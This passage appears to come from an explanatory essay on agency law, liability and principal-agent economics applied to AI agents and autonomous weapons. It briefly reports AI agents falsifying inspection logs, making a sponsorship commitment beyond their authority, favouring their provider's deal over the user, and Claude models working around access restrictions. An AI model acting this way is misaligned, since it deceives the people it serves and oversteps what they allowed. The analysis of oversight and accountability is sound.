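The company can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising an inspector. If it hired the inspector without finding out that a previous employer had dismissed the inspector for making up temperature readings, the diner could sue for negligent selection. If it ignored a series of false log entries, the diner could sue for negligent supervision. These claims can succeed even when the inspector acted outside the scope of employment. But the diner has to prove what the company failed to do, whereas vicarious liability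 requires proof only of the inspector's wrong and its connection with the job.

In longer chains, liability also depends on who appointed whom. An agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the orchestrator had permission to hire the inspector, the company can claim against the orchestrator for the skipped check, and the orchestrator can claim against the inspector. Tomašev and colleagues propose the same arrangement for chains of AI agents, so that no agent could escape accountability by blaming a subcontractor.

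Vicarious liability also determines how much the diner recovers when several parties are at fault. Suppose a jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the inspector, 10 per cent to the company for poor supervision and 30 per cent to the restaurant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) discusses a rule of American tort law that makes an employer liable for its employee's entire share. Under that rule, the company owes 70 per cent of the damages. If the inspector were a program whose share nobody had to pay, and the company and restaurant each owed only their own shares, the diner would recover only 40 per cent.

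### Why a blameless principal should pay

The main economic argument for vicarious liability is that many agents can't pay for the harm they do. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person is judgment-proof if their assets are too small to cover what a court might order them to pay. Liability gives such a person no financial reason to avoid harm beyond the value of those assets.

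Suppose a spoiled load costs diners 1,000, and ignore the company's own losses. As before, the check costs the inspector 30 and lowers the probability of spoilage from 0.4 to 0.1, so it prevents harm worth 300 on average. If only the inspector is liable, and only up to its assets *A*, it pays 0.4*A* on average if it skips the check and 0.1*A* + 30 if it makes the check. It will check only if *A* is at least 100. This threshold matches the bonus of 100 in the basic model because a damages award, like a withheld bonus, motivates the inspector only by the amount it actually loses.

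An inspector with assets of 50 will skip the check. Its expected liability is 20, so the company can hire it for 20 a load and has no reason to pay more for a proper check. The diners receive an average of 20 in compensation for an expected harm of 400. The company will also ship too much. If a load earns 100 before the costs of inspection and illness, the company makes 80 by shipping it, although even a properly checked load costs 130 in effort and expected illness.

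If the company is instead liable for the full 1,000, it pays 400 on average when the inspector skips the check. Offering the bonus of 100 for sound food lowers the total to 190, with 90 in bonuses and 100 in damages. Adding the door sensor from the basic model can cut the bonuses to 36 and the total to 136. Full liability therefore gives the company a reason to pay for checks and sensors, choose inspectors carefully, and avoid shipping the load that earns only 100.

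In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), Alan Sykes asked when it matters whether the agent or the principal is sued. It matters when the agent lacks money, dislikes risk, or can't easily bargain with the principal. A liable inspector that could pay 1,000 and was indifferent to risk would make the check of its own accord and ask for at least 130 to take the job. A liable company that could see whether the check was made would also spend 130. The choice of whom to sue would then make no difference, because the company and the inspector would adjust the pay to match.

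Sykes later used a similar approach in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability* (1988) to explain the limits of the doctrine. He argued that an employer should pay for wrongs that the business makes more likely. Employment gives the inspector an opportunity to falsify a log, but doesn't make a fight with a neighbour at home more likely. The argument also depends on the principal being able to pay. If a company moves its inspections into a subsidiary with 50 in the bank, the principal becomes as judgment-proof as the inspector.

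### When liability discourages detection

Strict liability gives a firm a reason to prevent wrongdoing by its agents, but it can also give the firm a reason not to look for it. Jennifer Arlen made this argument about crimes by employees in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Looking for wrongdoing may deter some of it, but it also produces records and witnesses that help the authorities prove the rest, and the firm then pays for each wrong they prove.

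Suppose a regulator fines the company 1,000 for every false "checked" entry it can prove. Inspectors make 10 false entries in 100 loads, and the regulator can prove a fifth of them, so the company expects to pay 2,000. If the company audits its inspectors, they make only 4 false entries, but the audit reports allow the regulator to prove 80 per cent of them. Expected fines rise to 3,200, and the company has to pay for the audits too. It will therefore choose not to audit, even though auditing would prevent most of the false entries.

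One remedy that Arlen and Reinier Kraakman examined in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) is to reduce the penalty when a firm monitors its agents and reports what it finds. If the fine for a reported entry is 250, the company expects to pay 200 for each false entry whether it audits (0.8 × 250) or not (0.2 × 1,000). Auditing no longer raises the expected fine for each false entry, so the company saves 200 for every one it deters. Its expected fines per 100 loads fall from 2,000 to 800, so auditing is worthwhile if it costs less than 1,200.

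American federal sentencing guidelines partly follow this approach by recommending lower fines for organisations that report their own offences or have an effective compliance programme. But it is hard to tell a genuine programme from a superficial one. If a company could get the lower fine by making reviewers approve 400 loads a day, it would set up monitoring only for show.

Fining the depot manager regardless of what they knew was enough to remove the incentive to avoid reading the sensor, because reading it didn't make a fine more likely. When checking also creates evidence that a regulator could use, strict liability has to be combined with a lower fine for those who report what they find.

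### Delegates that own nothing

An AI agent is an extreme case of a judgment-proof agent. In the calculation above, an inspection program has zero assets, so holding it liable would neither compensate anyone nor deter the program. The economic case for making someone else pay is therefore stronger for an AI agent than for a human employee. However, some of the legal rules depend on facts about the agent that are hard to establish for a program, or that may not exist.

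| Rule | What a court has to establish | Application to an inspection program |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | What the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted | A court could ask what a reasonable inspector would have understood |
| Apparent authority | What the principal's conduct led an outsider to believe | Works much as before, because it concerns people |
| Vicarious liability | An employment relationship and a wrong within its scope | Uncertain, because a program is not an employee and may have no purpose of its own |
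| Subagents | Who consented to the appointment | Possible if someone recorded the consent |
| Negligent selection or supervision | Whether the principal took reasonable care | Works much as before, because it concerns the company's conduct |

The liability rules that remain most workable concern the conduct of the people around the program. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a hiring program that screens job applicants in a way that reflects neither company policy nor any employee's intention. The employer may lack the control that vicarious liability traditionally requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent can create further agents without any record of the authority under which each acts, and that many exist only until their task is complete. A court might then be unable to find out who appointed the inspection agent that skipped the check.

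Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that a company could face a claim for negligent selection if it chooses an unsuitable AI agent. If that agent then chooses others, as the orchestrator does, they suggest that a claim against the company is more likely to be for negligent supervision.

*Acting with AI* (2026) compares failures by AI agents with existing legal categories, including negligent monitoring and, in extreme cases, frolic, where an employee departs from the job for their own purposes. In one of its cases, a user asks an AI agent to arrange speaking opportunities and meetings at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The paper concludes that such a general request should not authorise so large a commitment. The developer or deployer might be liable instead if the software could agree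 to payments without a spending cap or without asking for confirmation.

### Kolt on governing AI agents

Kolt analyses AI agents using the economic theory and the law of agency, and argues that the usual remedies from both work poorly on them. Like DeBardeleben, Kolt doubts that rewards and punishments can motivate a program. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program built to care about its own resources would have the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt also thinks that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which incentives don't fix. A larger reward would not help an inspection program that misreads an unfamiliar type of container, for example. Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work quickly and may do things that their principals can't evaluate, which is also why they are useful.

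Kolt's most important legal argument is that if a principal is liable only for agents it controls, a company can reduce its liability by controlling its AI agents less. A food company that closely supervised its inspection program might be liable for a skipped check, while one that left the program unsupervised could argue that the program had acted independently. Kolt therefore suggests assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it.

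The first of these criteria is close to counterfactual responsibility, but it is based on degrees of ability to prevent the outcome, not a guarantee of preventing it. It often favors holding the provider liable, because the provider can test and change the program. Suppose the provider could stop the program from making false entries at a cost of 5 per load, while the company could only catch them through audits costing 50 per load. The provider should then be liable. If the company were liable instead, it could pay the provider 5 for the improvement, but only if it could negotiate with the provider and tell a better program from a worse one. A customer that has to accept standard terms of service may be unable to do either.

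Kolt also identifies problems with two existing rules. Negligence usually covers only foreseeable harm, which could excuse too much of the harm caused by AI agents that behave unpredictably. The other rule holds agents with special skills to a higher standard of care. If courts applied it to AI, wealthy developers might avoid making specialised inspection programs and leave them to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety. Besides liability, Kolt recommends using records and identifiers to make AI agents visible to outsiders, and considering the interests of people other than the user.

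### Designing software instead of disciplining it

Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents can't be disciplined like people, but are more optimistic about using software to prevent harm. They treat agency law as a list of the harms to avoid. A principal has to sue a human agent over an unauthorised $50, whereas a payment system can refuse any amount above a $100 limit. Online services already require users to identify themselves, limit how many requests they can make, and reject requests they don't want. The food company could similarly set its dispatch system to hold every truck until it receives a temperature curve from inside the container.

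This is good advice for any limit that the company can specify in advance and another system can enforce, but it is less convincing as a general answer to disobedience. Desai and Riedl write that software can be required to inform its principal "with little room to disobey", but Anthropic's later disclosures describe Claude models working around restrictions on data and web access. A dispatch system that requires a temperature curve also needs a way to detect a fabricated one.

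Desai and Riedl are right that developers have neglected loyalty. In their example, a user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller has an identical model for $300, because the agent's provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, even if they kept within the budget and said nothing false. Desai and Riedl want developers to train for loyalty and disclosure as well as the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An inspection program supplied by a manufacturer of cooling units would need this training, because the manufacturer might prefer it to report fewer faults in those units.

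They also warn against taking the word "agent" too literally. The more independence people attribute to software, the more its makers will try to limit their liability for what it does, as Air Canada did. The label can also burden users. If the inspection program is legally the food company's agent, the company is its principal and the provider looks like a mere supplier. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* describes a comparable problem with AI-written code, where users could face disproportionate liability for security flaws they had no reasonable chance of detecting.

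One response is to recognise more than one principal. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to make principals strictly liable for harm caused by AI agents, with the developer and the deployer as possible joint principals. *Delegation Rights* (2026) instead divides responsibility by type of failure. The provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs. The platform on which the agent works would be responsible for carelessness in basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding required warnings. High-risk providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond, which would work like the inspector's deposit in the basic model.

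### Accept liability or stop and ask

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of AI agents. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In the shipment chain, the orchestrator could accept liability for the inspector or ask the head office whether to continue. The customer or the head office would then know whom to approach without tracing every handover.

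An orchestrating program can't pay, so the promise is worth only as much as the firm or insurer behind it. It is also expensive, because one load in ten spoils even if the inspector makes every check. A firm that promised to pay 1,000 for each spoiled load would have to charge at least 100 per load. Tomašev and colleagues describe a promise that covers only failures by agents lower down. That would be cheaper, but the parties would have to establish whether anyone had failed. With the failure rates in the earlier three-tier example, nobody had failed in 39 per cent of spoiled loads.

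An orchestrator that can stop and ask without losing anything, but bears the cost of failures, will ask every time, and the head office will soon approve requests without reading them. The company could pay a fee for each load the orchestrator accepts, or require a firebreak only where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. A firebreak just before a truck leaves is sensible because the inspector can still do any check that was missed.

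### The law in late 2026

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) cites the statute as evidence that the people and organisations behind an AI agent are generally accountable for what it does. If the diner sued in California, neither the food company nor the provider could argue in its defence that the inspection program skipped the check on its own.

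The statute doesn't make either of them automatically liable. The diner still has to prove a claim, and defendants can dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. The company might show that the cooling unit failed after the truck left, or that it had tested the program carefully and had no reason to distrust it. The California statute removes an excuse but doesn't set out how a company and its provider should share the cost.

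The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some victims. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise when a system continues to learn after release. If a defendant withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective, so producers gain less by keeping poor records or hiding them. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

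Under these rules, a diner made ill by the fish could claim against the provider if a defect in the inspection program caused the illness, without having to prove that the provider had been careless. The food company couldn't use the directive to recover the value of its cargo, because only natural persons can claim and property used exclusively for business is excluded. It would have to rely on its contract with the provider. A company that merely uses the program is not its producer, so the directive doesn't determine when users are liable.

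The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on providers and users but does not create its own system of compensation. Vicarious liability for AI agents in Europe therefore still depends mainly on national law.

### When a commander answers for subordinates

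Military law also holds superiors responsible for subordinates who may disobey, but prosecutors have to prove a failure by the commander, because a conviction over subordinates' crimes can lead to prison. A company can be vicariously liable without any fault, and the penalty is money.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, sets out the main elements of a commander's liability for crimes committed by forces under the commander's effective control. It applies if the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop them or to refer them for investigation and prosecution. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

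Each element makes it harder for a court to blame a commander because of rank alone. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. He said he had neither ordered nor known about the atrocities, and that American attacks had cut his communications. Critics thought the commission had punished him for his rank. The International Criminal Court demanded more in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops committed crimes in the Central African Republic. It convicted him in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a distant commander could do.

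A superior's order rarely excuses the person who carries it out. Under the Rome Statute, it can excuse a war crime only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A court martial convicted the American lieutenant William Calley of murder for killing civilians at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, although he said he was following orders from his captain, Ernest Medina. Medina denied giving such an order and was acquitted at a separate trial, where the judge told the jury that it could convict him only if it found that he actually knew about the killings.

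If the food company followed these rules, a manager would be responsible for a skipped check after receiving several false log entries and doing nothing about them, but not for every skipped check. An inspector that obeyed a plainly dangerous order to skip a check would also be responsible.

### Testing the elements on an autonomous weapon

Suppose a commander launches an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it attacks a bus full of civilians. Before launch, the commander may have had more control over the weapon than over a soldier, since the commander could restrict where and for how long it searched. But if the weapon lost its radio link, the commander may have been unable to stop it. A court would have to decide whether control at launch is enough to make the commander liable.

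The knowledge requirement is hard to apply for a different reason. A commander may know that a mistake is likely without knowing which attack will go wrong. If tests show that the weapon misidentifies 2 per cent of its targets, the probability of at least one such error over 50 attacks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Knowing this might support a charge of recklessness in using the weapon, where the law allows one, but it is not the same as knowing that subordinates are about to commit a crime.

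The commander could have prevented the attack by not using the weapon or by limiting where it could operate. Punishing the weapon afterwards would be meaningless, though the commander could withdraw it, report the incident and order an investigation. A commander who kept using it after a similar attack would be much easier to convict.

The most serious obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. War crimes usually require intention or knowledge, and a weapon that mistakes a bus for a military truck may have neither in the legal sense. If the weapon committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly with launching an unlawful attack, or treat a human operator as the subordinate. Both approaches work well if somebody intended to hit civilians, but not if everyone relied on a machine that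 seemed adequate.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, recommend treating the use of autonomous systems as a matter of command instead of continuous control. They model this on mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Under the Australian doctrine they use, the commander retains responsibility, authority and accountability. States discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have also moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

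Mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, so it comes close to assuming sincere compliance. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A commander who orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge can expect the lieutenant to know that the order doesn't permit shelling a nearby hospital. With a machine, the commander needs test evidence that it will interpret the order the same way.

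### Working and shirking in uniform

Armed forces can frustrate their political leaders without committing any crime that a court could punish. Peter Feaver applied the principal-agent model to this problem in *Armed Servants* (2003), with elected civilians as the principal and the American military as the agent. In his account, officers "work" when they do what the civilians would want if the civilians could see everything, and "shirk" when they pursue their own preferences instead. An officer can shirk even while working long hours, for example by preparing an inflated estimate of the troops needed for an intervention in the hope that the president will give up the idea.

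Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military, and officers decide whether to work or shirk. An officer's choice depends on how far the two sides disagree, how likely the civilians are to discover shirking, and how likely they are to punish it. Suppose an officer gains 20 by shirking to get a preferred policy and loses 100 if punished. If civilians discover shirking half the time and punish 30 per cent of the cases they discover, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, which is less than 20, so the officer shirks. If they discovered it every time, the expected penalty would be 30 and the officer would work. But if a politically weak president never dared to punish a popular general, better monitoring would not change the general's behaviour.

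Feaver used the model to explain why relations between civilians and officers changed after the Cold War. He argued that civilians monitored closely in both periods, but that the military mostly worked during the Cold War and shirked more in the 1990s, because the two sides disagreed more and officers had less reason to expect punishment. The argument is plausible, but preferences and expected punishments are hard to measure independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. Feaver also said that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers may advise against a foolish but lawful policy but shouldn't use deception to prevent it.

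Shirking is more likely to come from the people who configure an autonomous weapon than from the weapon itself, which has no view about whether a war is wise. If a government restricts strikes to armed vehicles, an officer who disagrees could set the software to count any vehicle near a military base as armed. The weapon would follow its settings exactly, and its log would record the attacks as authorised. Civilian overseers would have to inspect the settings as well as the log to find the disobedience.

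A fully obedient weapon would also remove the protection provided by a soldier's duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse illegal actions even when their principals ordered them. Such a system would need to recognise an unlawful order under pressure and with incomplete information, which human soldiers often find difficult. It would also have to report any refusal to its commander, because a weapon that silently ignored some orders would be very hard to distinguish from a faulty one.
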